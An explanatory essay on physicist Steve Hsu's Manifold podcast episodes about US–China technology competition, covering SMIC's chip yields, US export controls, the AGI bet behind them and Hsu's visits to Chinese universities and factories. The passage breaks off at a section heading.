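# Steve Hsu's Manifold podcast on US–China competition in AI and technology

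## Steve Hsu, the Manifold podcast and its episodes on China

Steve Hsu is a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University who has founded several technology companies and hosts a podcast called Manifold. Since 2022, he has argued in a series of episodes that people in the West underestimate China's engineers, factories, chip makers and artificial intelligence (AI) labs. He also argues that US export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, work against American interests.

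Hsu was previously Michigan State's senior vice president for research and innovation. His startups include SafeWeb, an internet privacy company, and Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos. He also advises venture capital firms. He researches what happens to quantum information when a black hole evaporates, and this work gets him invited to China. A three-week trip there in 2024 began with physics seminars in Shanghai and Beijing.

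Hsu's father studied at Lianda, a wartime university in Kunming, in China's far southwest. When Japan occupied northeastern China, three leading universities (Beijing, Tsinghua and Nankai) moved there and merged to form Lianda, which lasted eight years. Hsu went to Kunming in 2024 mainly to see where his father had studied.

In a joint episode with a British podcast in 2024, Hsu attributed his knowledge of China's technology to years of travel there for scientific and business work. He also said he had a long background in defense and intelligence, part of it not public. The CIA's venture fund invested in his first startup, an encryption company that developed ways to defeat the internet firewall China was building in the early 2000s. That makes him unlikely to be a mouthpiece for Beijing, but it doesn't qualify him in chip making. He was modest about that subject at first, telling a guest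 in 2022 that he was "not an expert" and was sure to get some things wrong; he had sat through many physics department talks on semiconductors but had never worked on them.

In *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* (mid-2026), Hsu said that he works with some venture funds and predicted that international investors would have to move more money into China over roughly ten years. He noted that Louis Gave, an earlier guest who says the same, runs a firm based in Hong Kong and is "a little bit talking his book". The same caution probably applies to Hsu, though less strongly, because of his work with venture funds.

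### What he starts from

Recording alone in a Shanghai hotel room in November 2024, Hsu told listeners that competition between the United States and China was the most important thing that would happen in human affairs in the next 20 years. "Everything else is secondary," he said, including the fighting in Gaza and a possible American war with Iran. He said the two countries compete in military and nuclear technology, semiconductors, AI and genetic engineering. AI is one of several fields for him, but the officials he argues with put it first.

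He offered this more as a premise than a conclusion, and went on to argue that outsiders easily get China wrong. He attributed this partly to distance and language, but mostly to how fast China changes. He said that someone who was the world's leading expert on China 10 or 15 years ago but had not kept up would now be badly calibrated. He recommends visiting China to see it firsthand.

On policy, Hsu is closer to a dove. In the 2024 joint episode he gave two explanations for Washington's turn away from free trade. The "cynical" one is that the United States liked open markets while it dominated them and changed its mind when a real competitor appeared. The other, which he called the apologist's, is that China subsidizes its companies unfairly and its military keeps getting stronger. He leaned toward the first. He thought that the United States probably could not contain China short of a world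 war, and that the best outcome was to accept a more influential China and go on trading and prospering. He acknowledged that war planners are paid to imagine the worst case, but complained that the whole system had come to favor their view too much.

"Hawk" is therefore an odd label for Hsu, since it usually means someone who favors confrontation, and he predicts US–China competition but opposes one of Washington's main tools for it. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) republished a thread in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called Hsu a "long-time China hawk" and used his Shanghai episode as evidence about Chinese AI policy. Hsu replied within days, in a statement that a commenter copied under the post. He accepted the word only in the sense that he had been describing US–China competition as unavoidable for more than a decade. He thought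 his views of what was happening in China were more realistic than those of most hawks, and said he tried to stick to description.

### The podcast and its China episodes

Manifold began in 2019, when Hsu and a co-host, Corey Washington, interviewed scientists and writers, including John Schulman of OpenAI on the language model GPT-2. The show is now in its second season, which restarted the numbering, so #4 below dates from 2022. Hsu releases an episode about every two weeks, usually 60 to 90 minutes long, and had reached #162 by May 2026. Most episodes are not about China. Of the twenty released between late August 2025 and late May 2026, six have China or a Chinese city in the title. Others cover embryo selection, the war in Ukraine and the risk of AI catastrophe.

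The main China episodes are these:

| Episode | Date | Guest or form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| #4 | February 2022 | Jon Y, maker of the Asianometry videos | The chip industry |
| #44 | September 2023 | TP Huang, who writes about Chinese technology on X | Huawei's new phone and the chip war |
| #65 | August 2024 | Victor, a founder who ran a company in Beijing for seven years | Myths about China; chip controls |
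| #72 | November 7, 2024 | Han Feizi, pseudonymous Asia Times columnist | Life and the economy in Beijing |
| #73 | November 21, 2024 | Hsu alone | *Letter from Shanghai*, a trip report |
| #84 | April 2025 | Joint episode | AI, China and tariffs |
| #94 | September 11, 2025 | Kyle Chan, Princeton researcher | The future of US–China competition |
| #96 | October 9, 2025 | Zixuan Li of the AI company Z.ai | The AI race seen from Beijing |
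| #99 | November 20, 2025 | Jian Lian, industrial analyst | Industrial policy |
| #104 | January 29, 2026 | Dan Wang, author of *Breakneck* | Whether China should keep every kind of manufacturing |
| #107 | March 12, 2026 | Taylor Ogan, investor | Shenzhen, recorded there |
| #113 | June 4, 2026 | Three Americans at Tsinghua, with Han Feizi | Elite universities and AI |
| #118 | Mid-2026 | Bohan Lou, venture investor | Chinese startups, chips and AI |

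In episode #118, Hsu said he had spent much of the spring at Tsinghua University and would return in the fall.

The format of an episode affects how far its claims can be relied on. In the interviews, the guest usually supplies the facts, and Hsu explains them to listeners and draws the broader conclusion. Lou, for example, reported that Chinese investors sometimes make founders promise to return the money within six to eight years and hold them personally liable if they don't, and that such cases end up in court. Hsu then explained that an American founder whose company fails owes nothing, and concluded that in this narrow sense China is the more capitalist country. Later in the same conversation, Hsu leads the discussion of chips and AI.

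His solo report, #73, has a different weakness, which is that nobody else can check his impressions. Hsu met venture capitalists and technology executives, but he warned listeners that much of what he had learned about China's chip makers was confidential, and he withheld most of the details. In joint episodes, which Manifold shares with another podcast, the other host often asks the questions and the opinions are mostly Hsu's. Hsu has also done a joint episode with Lou, on Lou's own show, Deus Ex Machina.

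Many of Hsu's guests live in China or have money or a career there. Ogan, whom Hsu interviewed in Shenzhen, runs Snowbull Capital, a fund that invests in Chinese technology companies. Jian Lian, according to Hsu's introduction, worked for a state-owned investor and took part in Made in China 2025, the government's program for advanced manufacturing. Manifold's *The Global AI Race* (2025) identifies Li as a director at the company he came to discuss. Such guests know things that a Washington analyst does not, and several of them benefit if listeners come away impressed. Chan and Wang, who write about China for a living, are less directly involved. None of the guests in the table helped write the US export controls. Hsu says he has debated the officials who did, but his listeners hear the officials' side from him.

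### How chips are made

Most of the dispute over the controls depends on a few facts about manufacturing. Companies such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Huawei design chips with specialized software. A factory, or fab, then builds the chips on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, only builds chips to other firms' orders, so there is no TSMC chip, as Hsu put it in #4. Intel has historically made its own products, and Samsung makes both its own chips and other firms'. China's leading contract manufacturer is SMIC, in Shanghai.

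The fab builds the circuit in layers, each with its own pattern. Jon Y told Hsu that a chip of the 3-nanometer generation has about 80 patterned layers and that each takes 15 to 20 steps, or well over a thousand steps in all. Losses compound across these steps. If there are 1,200 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the working chips intact, about 30% of the chips on the wafer work at the end (0.999 to the power of 1,200). At 99.99% per step, about 89% do. Engineers call this final share the yield.

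Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, decides whether a fab makes money, since a wafer costs about the same to process whether it carries three good chips or three hundred. Jon Y thought that outsiders focus too much on the machines and too little on yield. A fab improves by running wafers, he said, and most of TSMC's rivals run too few to recover what they spent on equipment. A working chip from a Chinese fab therefore proves that the fab can make one, but doesn't show what its yield is.

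"3-nanometer" and "7-nanometer" refer to generations of chip manufacturing, called process nodes. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means denser circuits that do more work with the same electricity.

What limits density is mostly lithography, the printing of each pattern with light. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

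line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to a little under 0.3 and hardly further. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines about 40 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Even with a smaller aperture, 0.33, and a less aggressive k, an EUV machine prints lines of about 13 nanometers.

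The finest wiring on a 7-nanometer chip needs lines of about 20 nanometers, too narrow for one DUV exposure. But a fab can use multi-patterning, exposing the same layer several times so that each pass fills in lines between those of the last. TSMC made its own first 7-nanometer chips this way in 2018. Multi-patterning adds steps for every layer, and each pass has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers. This raises costs and tends to lower yield, and both get worse at each finer node.

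Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. In 2022 Hsu said they cost $100 million to $200 million each. China is not allowed to buy them, and by 2026 Hsu considered this the main thing separating Chinese fabs from TSMC.

### US export controls from 2019 to 2026

The controls began with one company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that American firms needed a license to supply it. Huawei could still design chips and have TSMC make them until 2020, when the department extended the license requirement to chips made abroad with American tools or software, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The department added SMIC to the list in December 2020. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had meanwhile withheld the license ASML needed to ship an EUV machine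 to China.

The rules of October 7, 2022 went much further, because they applied to the whole country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security now required licenses for the most powerful AI chips, whoever the Chinese buyer was, and for equipment bound for Chinese fabs that made advanced processors or memory. It also barred Americans from helping those fabs without permission. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that exchanged data just slowly enough to fall under the limit. In October 2023 the bureau changed the limit to cover them. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls that year, and the Dutch controls covered the better DUV machines. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory as well, the fast memory that AI processors depend on.

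Under President Trump, the government has both tightened and loosened controls on chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. That December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The bureau changed its rules to match in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. These changes did not reopen the sale of EUV machines.

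By November 2026 the controls were still in force, and the quarrel in Washington was about enforcement. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026) discussed allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *America Wants to Stop China's AI* (Zhu, 2026) reported that officials had talked for months about restricting Megaspeed but had not added it to the export-control list. When asked why, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered, "Commerce has the pen."

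## Huawei's 2023 phone and Hsu's case against chip export controls

In late August 2023 Huawei began selling a new flagship phone, the Mate 60 Pro, and said almost nothing about the chip inside. TSMC had stopped making Huawei's chips three years earlier. Since then Huawei had bought phone chips from Qualcomm under US licenses that excluded 5G, and Apple had taken many of Huawei's Chinese customers. But the new phone ran at 5G speeds. The analysis firm TechInsights took one apart, found a Huawei-designed 7-nanometer processor, the Kirin 9000S, and concluded that SMIC had made it. The US commerce secretary was visiting China the week the phone went on sale, and people still disagree about whether Beijing approved the launch date.

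Hsu discussed the phone on Manifold soon afterwards with TP Huang, who follows Chinese chip companies closely and has a few contacts in the industry. Both admitted it had surprised them. Months earlier, Huang had heard a rumor that Huawei would make do with stacked 12-nanometer chips and had posted it online, but the actual chip was better. Judging from the tests, he thought it performed about as well as Qualcomm flagships one or two generations old, though it used a lot of power at full speed.

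### What the chip was worth to Huawei

Huang first estimated what Huawei would spend if it bought its chips from Qualcomm. If it sold 50 million phones in 2024 and bought Qualcomm's newest chip for each one at $180, a price he had seen quoted, it would pay $9 billion a year. With its own chip, Huawei pays only for manufacturing. The $9 billion figure is on the high side, since $180 was the top of Huang's price range. At $140 per chip, the total would be $7 billion.

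How much of this Huawei really saves depends on SMIC's yield. The cost of a working chip is

wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield),

so it varies as one over the yield, as Hsu pointed out. If yield falls from 70% to 50%, each working chip costs 40% more (0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4). Huawei could live with that, because its alternatives were to pay Qualcomm's profit margin or to have no 5G chip at all. Huang reckoned that SMIC could charge as much as TSMC did for a more advanced 5-nanometer wafer and still leave Huawei a margin of about 50%.

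At a 10% yield, a figure then going around online, the chips from one wafer might not save Huawei enough to cover the cost of processing it. Huang gave the chip's area as about 110 square millimeters, so just under 600 fit on a standard wafer. One wafer replaces about $52,000 worth of Qualcomm chips at a 50% yield, but about $10,000 worth at 10%.

Huang thought the yield was certainly above 50% and probably in the 70s, though he said that nobody outside Huawei and SMIC really knew. He based his guess on rumored orders. Huawei was said to be planning 60 million phones plus millions of tablets and computers, and he reasoned that it was unlikely to do so if most of the chips failed. Hsu agreed that the orders showed confidence, but noted that Huawei could be making a mistake.

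Some independent evidence supported Huang. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, recorded that September, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that different Mate 60 phones got similar benchmark scores. When Samsung struggled with a new process, scores for phones with the same Qualcomm chip had differed by as much as 10%. Patel called this soft evidence, but he did not believe the 10% yield either. Huang's guess has held up well. By 2025 Huawei was getting more than 50 million phone chips a year, and in Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, from mid-2026, the consultant Paul Triolo put their yield at over 90%.

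### The coordination argument

Drawing on his experience as a startup founder, Hsu said that a small company with good engineers can usually match an established product, but nobody wants to buy from it because it might run out of money or fail to deliver enough machines. So Chinese fabs preferred proven foreign tools, such as those of Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Chinese toolmakers never got the customers they needed in order to improve.

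Chinese fabs might all have gained in the long run from training local suppliers, but none had much reason to go first. Hsu called this a coordination problem and said US sanctions had solved it. Once the fabs could no longer count on foreign machines, they had to buy Chinese ones and help the manufacturers fix them. He also thought that lifting the controls would not undo this, because Chinese companies would fear that Washington might reimpose them.

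Huang gave the example of a fab SMIC had built in Beijing that was supposed to run without American equipment. According to an SMIC employee's account that Huang had read, the people responsible for yield objected. Their yield on a 28-nanometer process was 90% with Applied Materials' machines but only 75% with Chinese ones, and their bosses would blame them for the difference. Management went ahead anyway because sanctions might come. By the one-over-yield rule, the lower yield made each working chip 20% more expensive.

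It's a single secondhand story, and it supports Hsu's claim about motive more than his claim about technology. The fear of sanctions did push SMIC towards Chinese suppliers, apparently before the nationwide rules of October 2022. But a fifteen-point difference in yield is a real gap in quality, so the engineers who wanted American machines weren't simply being timid. Hsu was fairly careful, saying that he wasn't sure his account was accurate, that it might apply to only part of the production chain, and that EUV lithography would take China a long time.

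The Mate 60 is weak evidence for the argument, because SMIC made its chip largely with foreign machines. Patel told ChinaTalk that China could still buy every tool Intel had used for its comparable process, and could get the rest through shell companies and generous licensing. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, added that American toolmakers' exports to China had risen sharply. The show's host, Jordan Schneider, had recently counted about four notable Chinese toolmakers at a trade fair with some 600 exhibitors. In 2023, then, the controls had not yet forced Chinese fabs to give up foreign equipment, and the phone mostly showed that restricted tools were still getting through.

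The evidence from 2026 is better for Hsu. Triolo told Differentiated Understanding that the Chinese toolmakers Naura, AMEC and Piotech now compete with American companies outside China, which was inconceivable in 2022. He also said that when the controls made American companies pull their engineers out of Chinese fabs, Chinese and Japanese rivals learned from the machines left behind, an effect Hsu had not mentioned. Triolo advises companies hurt by the trade conflict and is a longtime critic of the controls, but he readily grants that they slowed China's production of AI chips.

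SMIC has gained a captive market. It had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with 93.7% of its capacity in use, and then told customers to expect higher prices, as James reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it coming from China, as Ma reported in the state-run Global Times in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

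Most of this success is in older kinds of chips. Hsiao (2026) concluded in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese fabs can now fill their lines and make money at mature nodes, but have not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips. This fits Hsu's caveat that his argument might cover only part of the chain, but the part it doesn't yet cover matters most for AI, which weakens his larger case.

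### "A few hundred thousand GPUs"

Near the end of #44, Huang said that chip production would not hold back Chinese AI, because phones use most of the wafers. Huang estimated that China would eventually need several hundred million phone chips but only "maybe a few hundred thousand GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models, and Hsu agreed.

Huang was right about the wafers, even though AI processors are much larger than phone chips and so have much lower yields. If defects land at random, a chip six times as large works only if all six phone-sized patches are free of them, so its yield is the phone chip's yield to the sixth power. A 70% yield becomes 12%, and a 90% yield becomes 53%. Even at 12%, a wafer with room for 80 such processors produces nine or ten good ones, so making 300,000 a year takes about 30,000 wafers. That is about a quarter of the 120,000 or so needed for fifty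 million phone chips at a 70% yield.

He was wrong about demand. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 to 300,000 AI processors in 2025 and said 600,000 were planned for 2026. So Huawei reached Huang's number about two years after the episode, but that was far from enough to meet demand. Nvidia was making about 5 million processors in 2025, and McGuire thought each was five or six times as powerful as Huawei's. He added that 600,000 Huawei chips would not fill Colossus 2, a single data center that Elon Musk was building.

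Chinese companies want more AI chips than they can get. Fifteen AI chip designers were competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometer capacity in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Triolo heard of a startup that lost part of its promised allocation when a big cloud company offered SMIC more money. Hsu now says a shortage of computing power is the main thing holding back Chinese labs. In fairness to both men, the largest AI models of 2023 needed only tens of thousands of processors, and few people expected demand to grow so fast. But the estimate was well over ten times too low for China to keep up with the United States, and Hsu had used it to argue that the controls would fail.

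### How far SMIC has come without EUV

SMIC has kept improving its process and makes the Kirin 9030 phone chip on the newest version, N+3. In a teardown for SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that N+3 packs circuits about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometer process that uses some EUV. The finest wires on SMIC's chip repeat every 32.5 nanometers. One DUV exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometers, and doubling the pattern once brings this down to 40, so SMIC has to double it twice.

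The drawbacks are more complexity, lower efficiency and worse control of the process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 good enough for phones but not viable for large data-center processors, because too few of those processors would work. N+3 also falls well short of the 5-nanometer process TSMC has sold since 2020.

Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuits. Its density targets for 2031 sound close to TSMC's most advanced plans, but SemiAnalysis warned that Huawei counts all the stacked layers against the area of a single package. By that method, an AMD processor already in development would be more than 50% denser than Huawei's 2031 target, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

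AI depends on total computing power, which is the number of processors times the power of each. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. He said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and that, under Huawei's own plans, the gap would grow to seventeen times within two years.

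Those plans have since changed slightly in Huawei's favor. In September 2026 the company brought its Ascend 960DT processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027, as Ma reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026), again for the Global Times. Triolo also expected SMIC to greatly expand its advanced capacity in the second half of 2026, perhaps doubling it. Doubling would raise the 4% figure to only 8%, even if Nvidia made no gains of its own.

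Hsu said in mid-2026 that if SMIC could buy EUV machines, it would compete strongly with TSMC and might even beat it. He admitted that this won't be tested, because China faces "a long, hard slog" before it has a machine of its own. Reports of a Chinese EUV prototype came out in late 2025, and CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discussed them. A prototype still needs much more development before it can run day and night in a fab. Bohan Lou, Hsu's guest in #118, guessed that China would make high-density chips domestically in five to ten years, perhaps sooner.

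### The bet on AGI

By 2026 Hsu's argument had shifted from whether the controls would work to their purpose. He told Lou about his debates with the Biden officials who wrote the controls. He had warned them that in the long run the controls would help China build a complete chip industry of its own, which would be a serious problem for the United States. The officials accepted that risk because they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within about five years, and believed that if China was behind when AGI arrived, it would never catch up. According to Hsu, the smarter officials openly acknowledge that they were betting on this.

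For the bet to succeed, AGI has to arrive before China's chip industry catches up, and the American lead at that point has to be large enough to last. Hsu doubts both. He said that nobody serious at the labs thinks AGI is "right around the corner", except perhaps Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom he wasn't sure he should call serious. He added that it could well happen in the next five years, depending on the definition. He also thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models was already too small to matter much in practice, which would mean the United States gave away the chip industry for nothing.

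The first of these doubts is weaker than Hsu makes it sound. If AGI could come within five years and Chinese fabs need five to ten years to catch up, the officials' bet could still succeed on his own timeline. His second doubt is stronger, because a lead of a few months isn't obviously worth losing an industry.

Supporters of the bet answer that a lead of a few months may soon matter much more. The leading labs already use AI to write much of the code for their next models. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power can do more of the work of researchers, and a country with 25 times as much can run far more experiments. AI then improves more each month, so a country that stays six months behind has a growing gap in what its AI can do. In a May 2025 debate, the former congressman Will Hurd compared AI to nuclear fission and stressed the advantage of reaching AGI first, according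 to Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled the head of a major lab telling him two or three years earlier that the controls only had to slow China down for "three or four years", and then the race would be over.

Mallaby himself no longer finds this convincing. He said companies have to build AI into their work, secure it and get their clients to agree, which takes years however clever the model is. McGuire added that Chinese labs get some benefit from every American advance, because they can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. He thought the gap might still widen, but he did not think China would stand still while the United States pulled ahead.

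### The officials' own defense

In The Spectator's *Have America's chips controls backfired?*, Hsu debated Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on relations with China who now works on AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit. McGuire has made the case for the controls in more detail, and his account of their purpose contradicts Hsu's. He told Mallaby that the White House expected AI to keep improving as computing power grew and wanted "as large of a lead as possible", whether or not any system qualified as AGI. He said it never tied the policy to a sudden explosion of machine intelligence.

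If McGuire is right, Hsu spent much of his 2026 argument criticizing a bet on AGI that the government didn't make. Both accounts can be true of different people, since McGuire conceded that some do think about the controls the way Hsu describes. But even if the case for the controls doesn't depend on AGI, a lead in AI still has to be worth more than whatever the United States loses in chips, which McGuire says is very little.

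Hsu often points out that China has caught up in one industry after another. McGuire agrees about the other industries but thinks advanced chips are the hardest case, because the machines China can't buy are the most complicated ever made. The competition is also different, because Western companies neglected solar panels and electric cars, as Schneider put it on ChinaTalk, while investors around the world are now pouring money into Nvidia and TSMC.

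McGuire estimated what Huawei would need to match Nvidia's output of computing power in 2027. Nvidia might make 7 or 8 million processors that year, each about 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, based on plans from autumn 2025, so Huawei would need about 200 million. Assuming yields of 30% in fabrication and 75% in packaging, he calculated that this would take 11 million wafers a year, about two-thirds of TSMC's total output. This is a good argument against parity in 2027, but it is not much evidence about 2035, which is closer to the period that worries Hsu.

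McGuire also acknowledges that the controls have gaps, which he sees as reasons to tighten them. Smugglers get chips into China, and Chinese labs can legally train their models on American companies' cloud computers. Large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could add as much computing power each year as the country can make for itself.

### What China would have done anyway

Some of what Hsu blames on the export controls would have happened without them, because China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Hsu assumes that China would otherwise have kept buying them when he claims that Washington "gave away" the chip industry. But Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and Made in China 2025 set targets for domestic chips. SMIC was shipping a first version of its 7-nanometer process before the rules of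 October 2022.

On the other hand, years of subsidies had not produced toolmakers that Chinese fabs wanted to use. O'Laughlin said in 2023 that they held only small niches or worked at much older nodes. They had funding but lacked willing customers, as Hsu's argument would predict, and their progress since then is hard to explain by subsidies alone. The controls probably sped them up by some years, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

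Chinese AI hardware would very likely be much better today without the controls. According to McGuire, Huawei's Ascend 910 processor, made by TSMC, beat Nvidia's best chip on paper in 2019. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC and designing chips for the world's best factories, and Chinese labs could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. SMIC would have had less reason to push its DUV machines so far, and the customers who now have no choice but to use it would have gone elsewhere.

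Washington's controls therefore held back China's AI computing power right away, by a large and measurable amount, but they also hastened the growth of a domestic supply chain whose full effect will only show in the 2030s. Hsu's argument leaves out China's restrictions on exports of gallium, graphite and rare earths, which Triolo blames on the controls. These restrictions have left some Japanese manufacturers short of materials. Chip factories need these materials too. Rare earths line the chambers of the machines that etch nearly every advanced chip, including Nvidia's.

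## Hsu's visits to China, 2024 to 2026: universities, factories and Western reporting

Hsu's confidence in Chinese industry comes partly from what people in China tell him. In late 2024 he spent three weeks there giving physics seminars, meeting investors and technology executives, and touring Shanghai with local listeners. In the first half of 2026 he recorded episodes in Shenzhen and at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

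In 2024 Hsu found what he called "quiet confidence" among scientists, investors and business people, who thought nothing the United States did could stop China's rise, even if China had to wait years for its own EUV machine. He said Chinese technologists often agree among themselves that Westerners can't compete in anything made in a factory. He attributed this partly to cheaper labor, but more to infrastructure, hard work and a government that cooperates well with companies.

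He also visited SMIC's plant in Shanghai and SMEE, a company trying to build China's lithography machines. A listener took him to dinner with SMIC leaders, all of them Taiwanese. Hsu recalled at Tsinghua that they hardly discussed EUV because it was so sensitive. A guest there told him that the government had raided research groups that looked into Huawei's EUV work, so people now avoid the subject.

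Conversations like these are useful for learning what insiders expect, because insiders know their own companies, but they don't show how close China is to having its own EUV machine. Most of the people Hsu met were also doing well, while China's official unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds who weren't students was about 17% in October 2024. Bohan Lou, the investor in episode #118, told Hsu that the economy had been weaker since the pandemic and that technology was almost the only part doing well.

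Hsu can also be quick to believe an insider. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he asked about a rumor that Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb, had found a better design than the American one. Hsu told listeners that someone there "who claimed to know" had confirmed it. But as far as he knew, none of the professors he talked to did classified work.

### Engineers and scientists

Hsu attributes China's rise mainly to its supply of capable people. In 2025 he told the researcher Kyle Chan that China has roughly as much human capital as the rest of the world combined. As an example, Hsu described a car factory that turns out a vehicle every minute, where somebody has to position the robot arms so that they can all work on the car at once. He said many people couldn't solve that problem. Chan added that every new factory needs staff with such skills.

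Hsu's claim about human capital is hard to test, but a narrower one, that China graduates five to ten times as many engineers as the United States, is about right. Around 2021 Chinese universities awarded roughly 1.4 million bachelor's degrees in engineering a year, and American universities about 125,000, a ratio of 11. China counts computer science as engineering, and adding about 105,000 American computer science degrees lowers the ratio to 6. China has more than four times as many people, so it produces about 1.4 times as many engineers per person when computer science is included.

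However, the number of degrees doesn't show how skilled the graduates are. *Computer science skills across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (Loyalka et al., 2019) compared final-year computer science students on a standardized exam. The Americans scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the Chinese, so the average American did better than nearly 80% of the Chinese students. Students at China's elite universities scored about the same as Americans in general. These results date from the 2010s and cover only one field, but they are a good reason not to assume that six times as many graduates means six times as much talent.

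China looks stronger at its top universities. Justin, an American PhD student at Tsinghua, told Hsu that its undergraduates are the best in the world, but he credited the entrance exam that selects them rather than the teaching. He thought most frontier research was still done in the United States and that China was far behind in theory. Alex, an American professor at Tsinghua, said that researchers in their twenties are about as strong as those at the best American universities, but that China has fewer outstanding people with 30 or 40 years' experience.

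More of the best students now stay in China. Justin described the Yao class, an elite computer science program at Tsinghua. It began with about 30 students a year, all of whom went to the United States for a degree or a job. It now has around 100, and he estimated that 50% to 60% go. By those numbers, the United States now gets about 50 to 60 of them a year, up from 30, and China keeps 40 to 50, up from none. But Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, told Hsu that about 90% of the leading AI researchers in one study had stayed in the United States. Hsu said he didn't know how the balance would turn out.

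Hsu is more critical of Chinese academia than his talk of human capital suggests. In 2024 professors told him that promotions and bonuses depend on how many papers a scientist publishes, which journals they appear in, and how often they are cited. He also described a "mafia like" system in which powerful professors push their own former students ahead of others. He thought this discouraged the deep, risky work that leads to new concepts. China has still built huge neutrino experiments and done good applied science, where the goal is clear and money and organization matter more. He added that Western universities are becoming more like this.

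Hsu saw some of this hierarchy himself. After his Shanghai seminar, the senior professors took him to a private dining room while the students and postdocs ate in the cafeteria, so he couldn't continue his conversation with the postdoc who had asked the most incisive questions. Chinese officials know about the problem. In 2020 the government told universities to stop paying bonuses for journal papers, but four years later Hsu's hosts were still complaining about the incentives. In 2026 Lou met a group of senior scientists who want better rewards for high-risk research.

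### Priorities from above, competition below

Hsu describes a Chinese economy in which the government chooses priorities and companies then compete for the market. As an example of the government's role, one of his Tsinghua guests cited a national plan that puts data centers in the western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. To illustrate the competition between companies, Hsu likes to describe ordering a car by phone in China. Lou said that some 30 vendors bid for the ride in a real-time auction. At a drone fair in Shenzhen, Lou found about 200 companies competing in every niche and wondered whether any of them made money.

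This competition helps explain why Chinese companies can produce so much and be worth so little. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect. If new rivals keep entering, prices fall towards cost, and most of the benefit goes to customers. Han Feizi, the columnist, pointed out to Hsu that Tesla is worth ten times as much as its Chinese rival BYD, although electric cars make up about 60% of the Chinese car market and 5% of the American one. He said an economist would call that a failure of the American industry, even though an investor would call it a success for Tesla.

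Hsu also thinks Americans overestimate how closely Beijing manages companies. In Shenzhen, Taylor Ogan told Hsu that he asks founders whether they needed permission for big decisions, and that often they didn't. People at Huawei had told Ogan that they didn't ask Beijing before launching the Mate 60, the phone with the surprising SMIC chip, during the US commerce secretary's visit. Ogan said they wanted to hit back at the United States and were proud of not needing approval.

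That is secondhand evidence from people with a reason to say it, since Huawei has spent years denying that it answers to the state. Ogan had also just said that only the head of a company can answer such questions, and that even the second-in-command wouldn't know. Unless his source was at the top, the story is evidence only of what Huawei employees believe about the launch.

Even if the story is true, Chinese companies' freedom has limits. Ogan called Shenzhen a special case and said that founders there wouldn't try some of the same things in Beijing. He also thought Huawei might have been punished if the launch had gone badly. Something similar happened to He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genomes of twin girls and spent three years in prison. Hsu, who had lunch with him in 2024, said the government didn't object when he announced the births, but went after him once Western scientists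 had condemned the work.

Ogan and Hsu both described Huawei as completely owned by its employees. Balding and Clarke found in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that a trade union committee legally owned about 99% of the holding company. Employees have "virtual" shares that pay them part of the profits but don't make them owners. This doesn't prove that the state controls Huawei, but who controls the company is less clear than Hsu suggested.

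### Industrial maximalism and Dan Wang's objections

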